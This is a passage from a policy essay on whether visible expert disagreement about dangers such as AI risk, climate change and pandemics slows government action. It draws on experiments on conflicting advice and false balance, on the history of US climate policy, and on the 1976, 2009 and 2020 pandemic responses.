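But the finding has limits that matter for AI. When the possible outcome was bad, Smithson's participants split almost evenly between conflict and vagueness, and losing control of AI would be a very bad outcome. A newer experiment suggests that the aversion depends on comparing conflict directly with vagueness. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) describes a design in which people choose between a certain $5 and a lottery with a larger prize. For some lotteries the odds are vague, and for others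 two sources give different odds. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information*, which appears to report the same experiment, found that people treated the two kinds of lottery alike when the alternative was the certain $5. They overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when choosing directly between a conflicting lottery and a vague one.

Ministers almost never get that direct choice. They have one set of advisers, who disagree, and may simply hear "somewhere from 1% to 20%". Contradiction doesn't always favour inaction. In some other experiments, people given contradictory forecasts leaned towards the worse one, perhaps because it seemed prudent.

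Visible disagreement does favour confident experts. Baillon (2012) found that when sources conflict, people give extra weight to those who express certainty. LeCun's "zero concerns" and Kokotajlo's 80% chance that AI kills everyone are therefore both likely to influence people more than a 5% estimate from an expert who explains why the number could be wrong.

### Two quotes and a headcount

Journalists can make experts look more divided than they are by giving two sides equal weight when expert opinion is lopsided. Critics of climate reporting have long complained about this "false balance". The obvious remedy is to quote both sides and say how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether that works under nearly ideal conditions.

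Participants saw a table showing exactly how many members of an expert panel were for, against or undecided. The panels were real, made up of film critics in some studies and economists in others. In half of the design, participants saw only the table. In the other half, they also read one comment from each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments. So when the table showed a large majority on one side, participants knew that one of the two comments came from a small minority.

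People who read the comments still perceived less agreement overall and were worse at telling lopsided panels from evenly split ones. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on issues where most experts agreed. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that about one-third fewer people saw a consensus.

Koehler suggests several mechanisms without testing between them. People are bad at discounting a vivid example, even when they know it was chosen for being unusual. Two opposing quotes also encourage readers to imagine two camps, which makes it easy to guess that experts are evenly split. A plain statement of the consensus may help more than a table. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of Balanced Climate Change Reporting* describes later experiments in which a sentence emphasising the consensus reduced the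 weight readers gave to climate contrarians.

Koehler measured people's impressions of what the experts believed, not people's own beliefs, and nobody's job or taxes depended on the film reviews. The result also applies only partly to AI. Researchers are divided over how dangerous AI is, so a programme that puts Hinton opposite LeCun on that question isn't falsely balanced. It becomes misleading when viewers assume that researchers are just as divided on questions where most of them agree, such as whether safety research deserves a higher priority, as most researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey thought it did. The sceptic who told the Forecasting Research Institute that a 1% risk was high would be a useful witness for a legislator, even though such a sceptic would make a poor opponent in a television debate.

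### How officials change their minds

Officials decide whether to slow AI development, and they may respond differently from voters because they have staff, experience and responsibility for the result. The best evidence on how officials handle research comes from international development. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) ran experiments at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Only 162 of the 526 eligible attendees completed the survey, mostly because the interviewers could work only during breaks. The respondents included government officials, aid agency staff and researchers.

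Each participant first spread probabilities over the possible effects of a programme, then saw the results of a study and did the same again. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with what Bayes' rule recommends:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (study result − old estimate)

Here *k* is the weight the official should give the study, which is larger when the study is precise and the official was unsure beforehand. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points and a study finds 5. If the study is as uncertain as the official's estimate, *k* is one-half and the new estimate should be 4. If the study's variance is four times that of the official's estimate, *k* falls to one-fifth and the new estimate should be only 3.4.

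Participants treated vague and precise studies too similarly, and they changed their views more in response to good news than bad. Together, these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule implies, and to give a range of likely effects 31% too narrow. Government officials were more optimistic and confident at the start than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but Vivalt and Coville did not find a significant difference between the two groups' biases. Participants did better when they saw a study's sample size instead of a margin of error.

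This suggests that admitting uncertainty may weaken a warning less than scientists fear. An official with this bias would react almost as strongly to METR's uncertain estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace as to an exact figure. But if the bias towards good news extends from aid programmes to dangers, an official who hears one alarming expert and one reassuring one will move further towards the reassuring expert's view.

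Vivalt and Coville did not test what happens when sources disagree, and they deliberately described the studies as repetitions of one another. They say that neglect of uncertainty might extend to differences between studies. An official who ignores the spread might average the experts' estimates. Averaging the 0.12% and 20% from the Forecasting Research Institute's two camps gives about 10%, which would be an extraordinary risk for any government to accept, so divided advice would push this official towards action. An official who reacts as Smithson's participants did might instead distrust both camps and put the question aside.

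*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) tested how politicians respond to research, in two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn what evaluation studies had found, valued larger studies more, and changed their beliefs when they got the results. In the other, telling mayors about research on reminder letters to taxpayers made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

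That is a big effect for a piece of information, and it is evidence that politicians sometimes listen to researchers. But reminder letters were about the easiest case one could choose. They were cheap and simple, they directly benefited the mayor's own budget, and no rival group of economists was saying that they don't work. Slowing AI development has none of those advantages. Hjort and colleagues showed that agreed evidence can change policy when there are few obstacles, but not how much of the 10 points would have remained if mayors had also heard from a dissenter.

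Other field experiments with politicians also did not test the effect of expert disagreement. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* interviews Adam Zelizer, who tested whether information changed legislators' positions by briefing about 75 of them in a southern American state, each on four bills picked at random from 16. The legislators heard from one source. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* is closer to the subject because it emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story and others expert information, but none mentioned that experts disagreed.

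### The missing experiment on AI

No experiment published since the start of 2025 seems to have randomly assigned members of the public or officials to see experts either agreeing or disagreeing about AI risk, though several have come close.

The most suggestive evidence is slightly older and very informal. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four polls of about 570 Americans in total, who estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, read an argument for worrying about it, and estimated again. In the first poll, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, many of them after saying that the argument was fairly compelling, and only 7 raised it. If people had been equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split that lopsided would happen only about 1% of the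 time. In the main poll, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it.

So seeing a reply to a warning may be enough to make people feel reassured rather than worried. But the organisers didn't randomly assign people to see counterarguments, and they describe the polls as "small and scrappy". People also read written counterarguments rather than the views of rival experts.

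An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all the arguments. It gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction, while participants' own initial estimates averaged 24%. A reader commenting on the results suspected that the 5% figure had drawn participants' estimates down towards it. If so, an expert warning can reassure people who were already more worried than the expert.

Studies since then have mostly varied the message without mentioning experts. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. It also found little strong evidence that prominent experts' warnings had increased public interest in regulation. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts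 of AI's environmental effects. The positive account reduced support for regulation, so a short text can change opinion on AI policy, whereas the 97% message did not change opinion on climate policy. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a trial with 1,500 planned participants, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, but its videos explain economics rather than expert disagreement.

Two studies exposed people to the argument itself. At the Harvard event in March 2026, the audience heard a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and then a conversation that covered both sides. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of the danger rose from about 50% to 70% among 89 people who answered before and after. Hearing objections evidently didn't cancel the warning's effect, but the event centered on one side's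 book and there was no comparison group. Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, short readings on AI safety did not significantly change the beliefs of 111 people with training in the field.

The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could give legislative staff the same evidence on automated AI research and the same average expert estimate of the danger. They would tell half the staff that the experts shared that estimate but were unsure of it, and the other half that the experts were split between very low and very high estimates. They could then ask how likely the staff thought the danger was, where they would rank it among next year's business, and whether they would recommend a specific bill. Comparing the two groups' answers to each question would show whether disagreement lowers the staff's estimate of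 the danger or the priority they give it.

### How large the effect could be

Until someone tests this directly, the climate results allow only a rough guess. If public argument over AI lowered people's estimates of expert agreement by three times as much as the 97% message raised them, and everything else changed in proportion, belief in the danger would fall by 0.3 standard deviations. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 38th. Support for action would fall by 0.06 standard deviations, enough to reduce a 55% majority for a slowdown to about 53%. If the effect on support were at the top of Većkalov and colleagues' margin of error, support would fall to about 45%, which is no longer a majority.

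The proportional assumption is doubtful, because Aklin and Urpelainen's results imply that the first few dissenters cause most of the loss of support. Still, the range indicates that disagreement could decide a close vote but is unlikely to turn strong public support into indifference.

Experiments show that visible disagreement affects people's beliefs about a danger, though the effect is clearest a step earlier, when people judge what the experts think. Koehler's finding that readers saw too little agreement to guide policy suggests that disagreement may also affect the next stage, priority, but nobody has measured whether officials move a contested danger down their agenda. There is little research on the final stage, decision. Hjort and colleagues studied mayors' decisions, but those mayors had no dispute to deal with.

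Public belief may not have been lacking anyway. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that polls already showed majorities in favour of regulating AI. By September 2026, nearly three-quarters of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, after years of watching experts argue about it. A few points more or less of public support can't explain much of what Congress failed to do that month, so if disagreement held Congress back, it probably did so by influencing legislators directly, and these experiments have barely tested legislators.

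## Did disputed science delay climate policy?

Few experiments have tested how legislators respond to divided experts, but the history of climate policy offers some evidence. Between 1979 and 2002, scientists grew steadily more certain about climate change, yet for the most part American policy did not become much stronger. This suggests that scientific disagreement was not the main thing holding the government back. Still, companies that opposed regulation spent money to keep the disagreement alive, so they evidently thought it was useful.

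### A warning during an energy crisis

President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers reported in 1965 that rising carbon dioxide might noticeably change the climate by 2000. The following year, a National Academy of Sciences panel warned against "dire predictions," according to Physics Today. An academy group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney later produced a firmer assessment, the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), usually called the Charney report.

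Charney's group had little time, so it asked only how much the planet would warm if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubled. It estimated about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way. The group looked for any physical effect that could make the warming negligible and found none, though it thought the oceans might delay the warming by several decades. It did not try to predict the effects on society. A retrospective, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, found many of these conclusions still valid after 30 more years of research.

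The warning came when the US government wanted to burn more coal. President Carter had proposed an $88 billion plan to make liquid fuel from coal and shale to reduce the country's dependence on Middle Eastern oil. In *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy*, Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel (2010) describe how a few scientists objected that the plan would worsen the carbon dioxide problem. Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, was unmoved, and in April 1980 he complained that a draft report from another White House office was spreading alarm about hazards that were still "so speculative and uncertain".

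Two months later Congress passed the Energy Security Act. It created a corporation to promote synthetic fuels, with a goal of two million barrels a day by 1992, and ordered a three-year academy study of the carbon dioxide that burning such fuels would release. Congress took the warning seriously enough to pay for research but gave energy supply a higher priority. The CO2 Newsletter reported at the time that the study's budget had fallen to $600,000, from an original range of $730,000 to $1.25 million. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on a separate research plan for the Department of Energy, later wrote that the plan's ambitions "ended with the 1980 Presidential election" (quoted in *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes*).

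Most scientists were not asking for limits on emissions at this point. JASON, a group of scientists who mainly advise the government on defence, predicted in 1979 that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 2–3°C and the poles by 10°C. But it concluded that the uncertainties were too great for "far-reaching actions".

### The quarrel over *Changing Climate*

In October 1983 the academy published *Changing Climate*, the study that Congress had ordered. Its committee, chaired by the physicist William Nierenberg, expected carbon dioxide to reach about twice its earlier level around 2070 and the sea to rise by about 70 centimetres in a century. The committee was "deeply concerned" and warned that "we may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined". But it recommended more research, including on alternative fuels, and no immediate change in energy policy. Nierenberg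 summed up the message as "concern, but not panic".

Two days earlier the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had published a much more alarming report, which predicted warming of more than 5°C by 2100. The Reagan administration used *Changing Climate* to argue that the EPA had exaggerated. But the two reports came to much the same conclusion about policy, and neither recommended cutting emissions. The EPA calculated that even a complete ban on coal and shale oil from 2000 would only reduce the warming to 3.5°C, and it considered such a ban politically and economically infeasible.

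Historians have since argued over whether *Changing Climate* was honest. In 2008 Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused its chairman, William Nierenberg, of playing down the physical scientists' concerns and favouring the committee's economists. They say scientists were starting to agree that emissions needed limits, and that Nierenberg weakened the report's summary because he thought people would easily adapt. His son Nicolas was the lead author of a reply in 2010. The family connection is a reason to check the reply's evidence carefully, but not to ignore it.

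Much of that evidence comes from the committee's own papers. The minutes show a dispute about the amount of carbon released by deforestation, but no split between scientists and economists over the report's conclusions. A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote most of the summary, and the committee spent two days going over it. Economists took part because Congress had asked about economic and social effects. All but two of the outside reviewers thought the draft was generally well balanced. One of the two wanted it to do more to calm extreme fears. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that it gave an impression of "let's cool it", and wanted it to promote nuclear power.

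This reply is convincing about the committee, but it has gaps. The exact draft that the reviewers read and the committee's answer to them could not be found, and the reply relies partly on the memory of John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, who had his own work to defend. In November 1983 Perry joked to the chairman that nobody was "picking a fight with us", which suggests that scientists were content. Edward Frieman, a physicist who had worked with the chairman in JASON, gave a different explanation in 2007: "We knew it was garbage, so we just ignored it." The quotation appears in Oreskes and Conway's book *Merchants of Doubt*, which is excerpted in the blog post *Climate Science 1* (2013). Frieman was speaking more than 23 years later, when the science looked very different, but his remark shows that a lack of protest can't prove agreement.

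In 1984 the chairman helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank that became a leading source of doubt about global warming. That makes the accusation easier to believe, but his views in 1989 are weak evidence of his motives in 1983.

An official reading *Changing Climate* in 1983 did not have these archives. Someone who sincerely wants more research before regulation gives the same advice, and can cite the same uncertainties, as someone who wants to prevent regulation for ever. One way to tell them apart is to see whether their demands change once the research is done.

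### From Hansen to Luntz

Research did follow over the next two decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments, published its first three assessments in 1990, 1995 and 2001, and each time it was more confident that people were warming the planet.

| Event | What most climate scientists held | Who dissented | What the US government did |
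|---|---|---|---|
| 1988: James Hansen of NASA tells a Senate committee that global warming has begun | Greenhouse gases would warm the planet, but it was early to say that the effect had appeared | Many of Hansen's colleagues, about his confidence rather than the basic physics | Supported the new IPCC and more research, without limiting emissions |
| 1992: UN climate convention | Emissions would cause further warming, though clear detection might take a decade or more | A small group, including the Marshall Institute, which emphasised the sun | Joined the convention after resisting binding targets |
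| 1997: Byrd-Hagel resolution | The evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on climate | A small group with strong support from industry | The Senate voted 95–0 against joining a treaty like the one then under negotiation |
| 2002: Luntz memo | Greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the past 50 years | Very few climate scientists | Had rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, and set a voluntary goal instead |

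Under the 1992 climate convention, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. When President George H. W. Bush signed it and the Senate approved it, the United States formally accepted that it should act before the science was complete. But the convention required very little action at the time. Rich countries were only asked to aim to bring their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, and the target wasn't binding. American emissions rose by more than a tenth over the decade.

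In 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels. The House passed it, but the Senate dropped it after opposition from manufacturers, farmers and senators from energy-producing states.

The Byrd-Hagel resolution is even harder to explain by scientific disagreement. Its sponsors were Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It opposed any agreement that limited rich countries' emissions without binding developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Neither condition depends on whether people are warming the planet. Senators who wanted strong climate policy, such as John Kerry, voted for it along with senators who doubted the science. Negotiators agreed the Kyoto Protocol that December without binding limits for developing countries, and Clinton's administration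 signed it but never asked the Senate to approve it.

The White House emphasized scientific doubt more after scientists themselves had become less doubtful. In March 2001 President George W. Bush explained his opposition to Kyoto by citing its cost, the exemption for developing countries and the "incomplete state of scientific knowledge". Frank Press had made a similar argument in 1980, when the state of the science supported it much better. In 2002 Bush announced a voluntary goal of cutting emissions per dollar of economic output by 18% in ten years. If the economy grew by 3% a year, it would be 34% larger by then, so the country could meet the goal while total emissions rose by about 10%.

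In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz told his party that voters believed scientists had not reached a consensus, and that they would change their views if they came to think the question was settled. He therefore advised Republicans to keep stressing the lack of certainty, even though "the scientific debate is closing [against us] but not yet closed." This is direct evidence that a political adviser expected disagreement to weaken public support. But the memo came after the Senate vote and the rejection of Kyoto, so it can't explain either.

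### How to manufacture doubt

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Conway trace the method to the tobacco industry. Cigarette companies facing evidence that smoking causes cancer only needed the question to look open, not to prove that smoking was safe, because people don't usually expect a government to regulate a product while scientists are still arguing about it. Some of the same people later worked on climate. The physicist Frederick Seitz, another founder of the Marshall Institute, had run a medical research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds.

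The first part of the method is to fund or promote dissenters. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, drafted a plan to recruit and train scientists who were new to the public debate. The plan's measure of success was whether average citizens recognised the uncertainties in climate science. Such a campaign doesn't need many scientists. Aklin and Urpelainen found in an experiment that even a small dissenting minority can reduce support for environmental policy.

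Another tactic is to stress real scientific uncertainties. In the 1990s scientists didn't know how clouds would respond to warming, so they were unsure how much the planet would warm. A campaigner could present this as doubt about whether people were causing the warming. This is hard for a journalist or an official to correct, because each statement might be accurate even though the overall impression is wrong.

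The campaigner also demands certainty before any action. Science rarely provides it, and once researchers answer one question, the campaigner can move on to the next. In 2000 Lee Raymond, the chief executive of ExxonMobil, wrote that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions or justify "drastic measures". In 2013 his successor, Rex Tillerson, was still emphasising uncertainty about the main causes of climate change.

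Exxon's own scientists had made reasonable predictions decades earlier. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes collected every projection they could find in the company's internal documents and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003. They found 16 projections in 12 documents, and 10 were consistent with the warming that followed. Some documents gave separate projections for high and low emissions, so they also counted each set of projections once, and found that 10 of 12 were consistent.

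They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of simply assuming no warming:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a "no warming" forecast)

A perfect projection scores 100%, and one no more accurate than a no-warming forecast scores zero. The models that Exxon's scientists built or ran themselves averaged 72%, so their errors were a little over a quarter as large as those of a no-warming forecast. The projections Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Exxon's scientists also predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in 2000, give or take five years. In 2000, Raymond's report said scientists could not yet confirm that fossil fuels had caused significant warming.

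Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have advised on lawsuits against oil companies, but anyone can check the projections against the temperature record. The projections are strong evidence that the company's leaders expressed more doubt in public than its scientists' work supported. They are weaker evidence that the company kept governments uninformed, because five of the 12 documents were published papers, independent scientists were making similar projections, and senators could have asked the National Academy what to expect.

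### Balanced newspapers

Manufactured doubt reached the public partly through ordinary journalism. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined a random sample of climate articles published from 1988 to 2002 in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*. They sorted the articles by how much attention each gave to the view that people were contributing to global warming and to the view that natural variation could explain it.

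About 53% of the articles gave the two views roughly equal attention. Another 35% mentioned both but emphasised the human contribution, and 6% presented only the human contribution. The remaining 6% mainly cast doubt on it. Few articles disputed the mainstream view, but more than half could have left readers thinking that scientists were evenly divided.

Some of that balance was justified. In 1990 the IPCC said that the warming so far could be largely natural, so an article that year had good reason to mention natural variation. The same article would have been misleading in 2001. It is also unclear whether newspapers influenced politicians or the other way round. Reporters in Washington quote people in power, so once senators and White House officials expressed doubt, a balanced article was bound to include it. Maxwell Boykoff repeated the count for later years and found that by 2005 and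 2006 coverage in American newspapers no longer differed significantly from the scientific consensus. If balanced coverage had been the main obstacle, strong legislation should then have become much easier to pass.

### Who pays

Passing climate policy became only slightly easier. The US House narrowly passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. Canada's government withdrew from Kyoto in 2011, and Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014. France is a particularly clear case because President Emmanuel Macron was an outspoken supporter of climate action. In December 2018 his government abandoned a planned rise in fuel taxes after weeks of protests. Drivers from small towns and rural areas had started the protests because they would have to pay the higher taxes, and few of them were objecting to climate science.

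Some governments had also acted while the science was much less certain, as many did on the ozone layer in 1987. Sweden introduced a carbon tax in 1991, when the IPCC still thought clear detection of human-caused warming was probably at least a decade away. Swedish and American officials could read the same research, so scientific uncertainty alone can't explain why they made different decisions. Two years later Sweden began taxing industry at a much lower rate than households, which suggests that the political difficulty was in taxing industry.

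Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, argue that climate politics is mainly a fight within countries over who wins and loses. A limit on carbon threatens coal miners, oil companies and people with long commutes, while it helps makers of wind turbines and people whose homes are likely to flood. Policy depends on which side is stronger, and the losers have an advantage because they know who they are and their losses would come soon. Aklin and Mildenberger mainly argue against the theory that each country avoids cutting its emissions because it hopes to benefit from other countries' cuts. They didn't measure the effect of scientific doubt, but if they are right, settling the science would leave most of the opposition in place.

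They reason that if the rival theory were right and countries were mainly trying to benefit from one another's efforts, governments would match each other's policies and do little without a treaty to enforce cooperation. They find weak evidence of either. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, question whether the theory makes those predictions. The Byrd-Hagel resolution fits both accounts. Its demand that developing countries accept limits could reflect a fear that they would benefit from American sacrifice, or it could be a useful argument for threatened American industries. Republican leaders' references to China in September 2026 are ambiguous in the same way. On either account, cost did more than scientific doubt to stop the Senate.

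The effects of doubt and cost are hard to separate completely, because the industries that expected to pay for climate policy also funded the doubt. A senator from a coal state could tell voters that the science was unsettled, which was more acceptable than saying that the state's mines mattered more than the climate. Without that argument, some senators might have found a vote against climate policy harder to defend, though their number can't be known. The oil industry's campaign may well have delayed modest measures by several years, but the defeats that followed make it unlikely that the campaign was the main reason the United States lacked strong ones.

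The history also suggests that government inertia takes different forms at different times. In 1983 the government asked experts for advice and followed their recommendation to wait, which is close to a considered decision. By 2001 the advice had changed but the policy had hardly moved, and officials were giving a reason that their own scientific advisers no longer supported. In June of that year the National Academy, at the White House's request, reviewed the science and broadly endorsed the IPCC's conclusions.

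The climate case is a limited guide to AI, partly because AI may develop much faster. In 1980 a panel led by the economist Thomas Schelling told the academy, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop." That was a reasonable bet about carbon dioxide, whose concentration was expected to take most of a century to double, but it would be much riskier for AI. Amodei thought in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be 6 to 12 months away. Even at the time of Byrd-Hagel, 18 years after the Charney report, the United States could still have cut its emissions in time to prevent much of the warming, but an intelligence explosion might leave no comparable second chance.

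The other difference is that oil companies publicly doubted a danger their own scientists had described, whereas several AI companies warn publicly about the dangers of AI. Anyone who saw Exxon's files in 2000 would have found reasons to take the warning more seriously than the company did. An AI company's files might also show that the danger was worse than its leaders admitted, or that they had exaggerated it.

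## Why did pandemic warnings fail to bring timely action?

Climate scientists had decades to make their case, but in a pandemic a government may have only weeks to act, usually before anyone knows how deadly the disease is. It can fail by not preparing in the years before, or by responding too slowly once people fall ill. It can also act on a warning that turns out to be false, as the United States did in 1976, and officials who remember that mistake may hesitate next time.

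### The pandemic that never came

In January 1976 a new influenza virus spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died, and blood tests suggested that more than 200 had been infected. The virus resembled the one that scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, and few people under 50 had any immunity. Nobody found it spreading anywhere else. But manufacturers needed months to grow a vaccine in hens' eggs, so the government had to order one in the spring to have it by autumn.

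*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) describes how the uncertainty disappeared as the warning moved up through the government. Experts privately put the chance of a pandemic at about 2% to 20%, but nobody gave officials these numbers. David Mathews, the health secretary, told the White House budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. On 24 March President Ford asked a roomful of scientists, including the polio vaccine pioneers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, whether anyone disagreed with mass vaccination, and offered to hear doubts in private. Nobody raised any, and the same day he announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country.

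More than 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December. The disease never reappeared. But the vaccine seemed to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill, for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases. Public health authorities lost credibility, and the practical consequences came almost at once. Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, recalls in an introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's book that less than two weeks after taking office, he had to decide whether to release flu vaccine that the government was holding back because of the side effect.

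Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for deciding more than they had to. They could have ordered the vaccine in the spring, stored it, and waited for a second outbreak before injecting anyone. A member of the vaccine advisory committee had raised that option in March, but Ford never seriously considered it. The episode supports the idea that expert agreement makes governments act, since Ford saw a united group of experts and moved within two weeks of receiving the proposal. It also shows a danger of apparent agreement, because a president who had heard "somewhere between 2% and 20%" might have asked about stockpiling the vaccine.

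### The mild pandemic of 2009

Another swine flu virus did cause a pandemic in 2009, though a much milder one than governments had feared. That July, British officials gave 65,000 deaths as their "reasonable worst case", the worst outcome they considered realistic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) puts the country's official toll at 457. Laboratories confirmed about 18,000 deaths worldwide, but the Inquiry also gives an estimate of 284,000.

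In 2010 a report to the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of exaggerating the threat and causing governments to waste money. Journalists writing in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found that some of the scientists who had helped draft the WHO's guidance had done paid work for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. Critics of AI companies later made a similar charge. Harvey Fineberg, who had co-written the book on 1976, led an independent review of the WHO's conduct. In 2011 the review found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the WHO for keeping its advisers' names secret and lacking a good measure of severity. The WHO declared a pandemic according to how far a disease had spread, so a correct declaration could still frighten people more than the disease justified.

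### Did the false alarms make officials slower?

Memories of the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign may have delayed action in 2009, but the evidence is thin. *Flu's Fine Line*, published by Government Executive in June 2009, recalled the campaign and described the president as caught between neglecting public health and giving Americans an unnecessary treatment. The government still ordered vaccine quickly. Officials stressed that making a vaccine and deciding to use it were separate decisions, which was the lesson Neustadt and Fineberg had drawn from 1976. About 80 million Americans were eventually vaccinated, though much of the vaccine arrived after the autumn peak because production was slow.

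France is a better example of a false alarm that did harm. Its health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine in 2009, and critics ridiculed her when only about six million people wanted one. Over the next decade the state's stock of surgical masks fell from around a billion to little more than 100 million, and hospitals ran short in March 2020. Ridicule was probably only part of the reason, since the government made employers responsible for their own staff's masks in 2013 and later did not replace most of the old stock that inspectors found unusable.

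The WHO declared Covid-19 an international emergency, its highest formal level of alarm, on 30 January 2020, but most Western governments did little in response. It didn't call Covid-19 a pandemic until 11 March, and some people have blamed that caution on the criticism of its response to swine flu in 2009. Given how little governments did after the January declaration, a bolder WHO might not have changed much.

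Research on tornadoes gives more direct evidence that false alarms can be deadly. In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of past warnings had been false. That result concerns residents deciding whether to take shelter, and nobody has shown the same effect in health ministers, who face too few pandemics for a statistical test.

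### Agreement without preparation

British officials had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest threats to the country for years, and no group of dissenting scientists disputed this. In October 2016, about 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe flu pandemic. It found that the country's plans and resources could not meet the extreme demands of one. Peters, writing for the local government magazine *The MJ*, reports that the government kept the lessons secret from councils, which would have had to carry out much of the response. By June 2020 the government had completed work on only eight of the 22 lessons, having moved many of the staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit.

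The United States ran a similar exercise, Crimson Contagion, between January and August 2019. In its scenario, a flu virus arrived from China, made 110 million Americans ill and killed 586,000. Officials found that federal agencies were unsure who was in charge, that states did not know how to obtain equipment, and that the country couldn't quickly make enough of it. They drafted their conclusions in October, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases of Covid-19. Also in October, an international index of health security ranked the United States first for preparedness and Britain second.

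Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its strategy dated from 2011, dealt almost entirely with flu, and focused on coping with deaths instead of preventing the disease's spread. The government's 2017 risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic flu but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. Hallett also found that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did too little to challenge it. More disagreement would have helped if it had led someone to ask what would happen if the next virus were not flu.

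Preparation therefore failed in the later stages between warning and action. Officials believed a pandemic was coming, but they gave it low priority and left much of the agreed work undone. Spending is a rough measure of that priority. Public Health England, the agency responsible for tracking outbreaks, had a budget of £287 million in 2019/20. The government later allocated £37 billion to testing and tracing, almost 130 times as much.

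### Three weeks in March

Once the virus was spreading, Britain's scientific advice came mainly from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE). Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, ran its meetings and briefed the prime minister, Boris Johnson. A subgroup called SPI-M-O brought together the teams modelling the epidemic.

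| Date in 2020 | Advice | Government action |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | SAGE holds a precautionary meeting and cannot say whether it will need another | No restrictions on daily life |
| 2 March | Modellers warn that the virus could kill more than 500,000 people | Johnson chairs the emergency committee on the virus for the first time |
| 12 and 13 March | SAGE finds that Britain has more cases than it had expected | People with symptoms must stay at home for a week, and most community testing stops |
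| 16 March | SPI-M-O agrees that existing measures will probably not save intensive care from being overwhelmed | Johnson asks everyone to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 23 March | SAGE finds that the virus is spreading faster than it had thought | Johnson orders people to stay at home |

Hallett's *Module 2 Report* called February "a lost month". All four UK governments knew that the virus might infect 80% of the population in the worst case and that their testing and tracing systems were inadequate. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* notes that ministers in Northern Ireland and Scotland discussed the virus only under "any other business" until 24 and 25 February.

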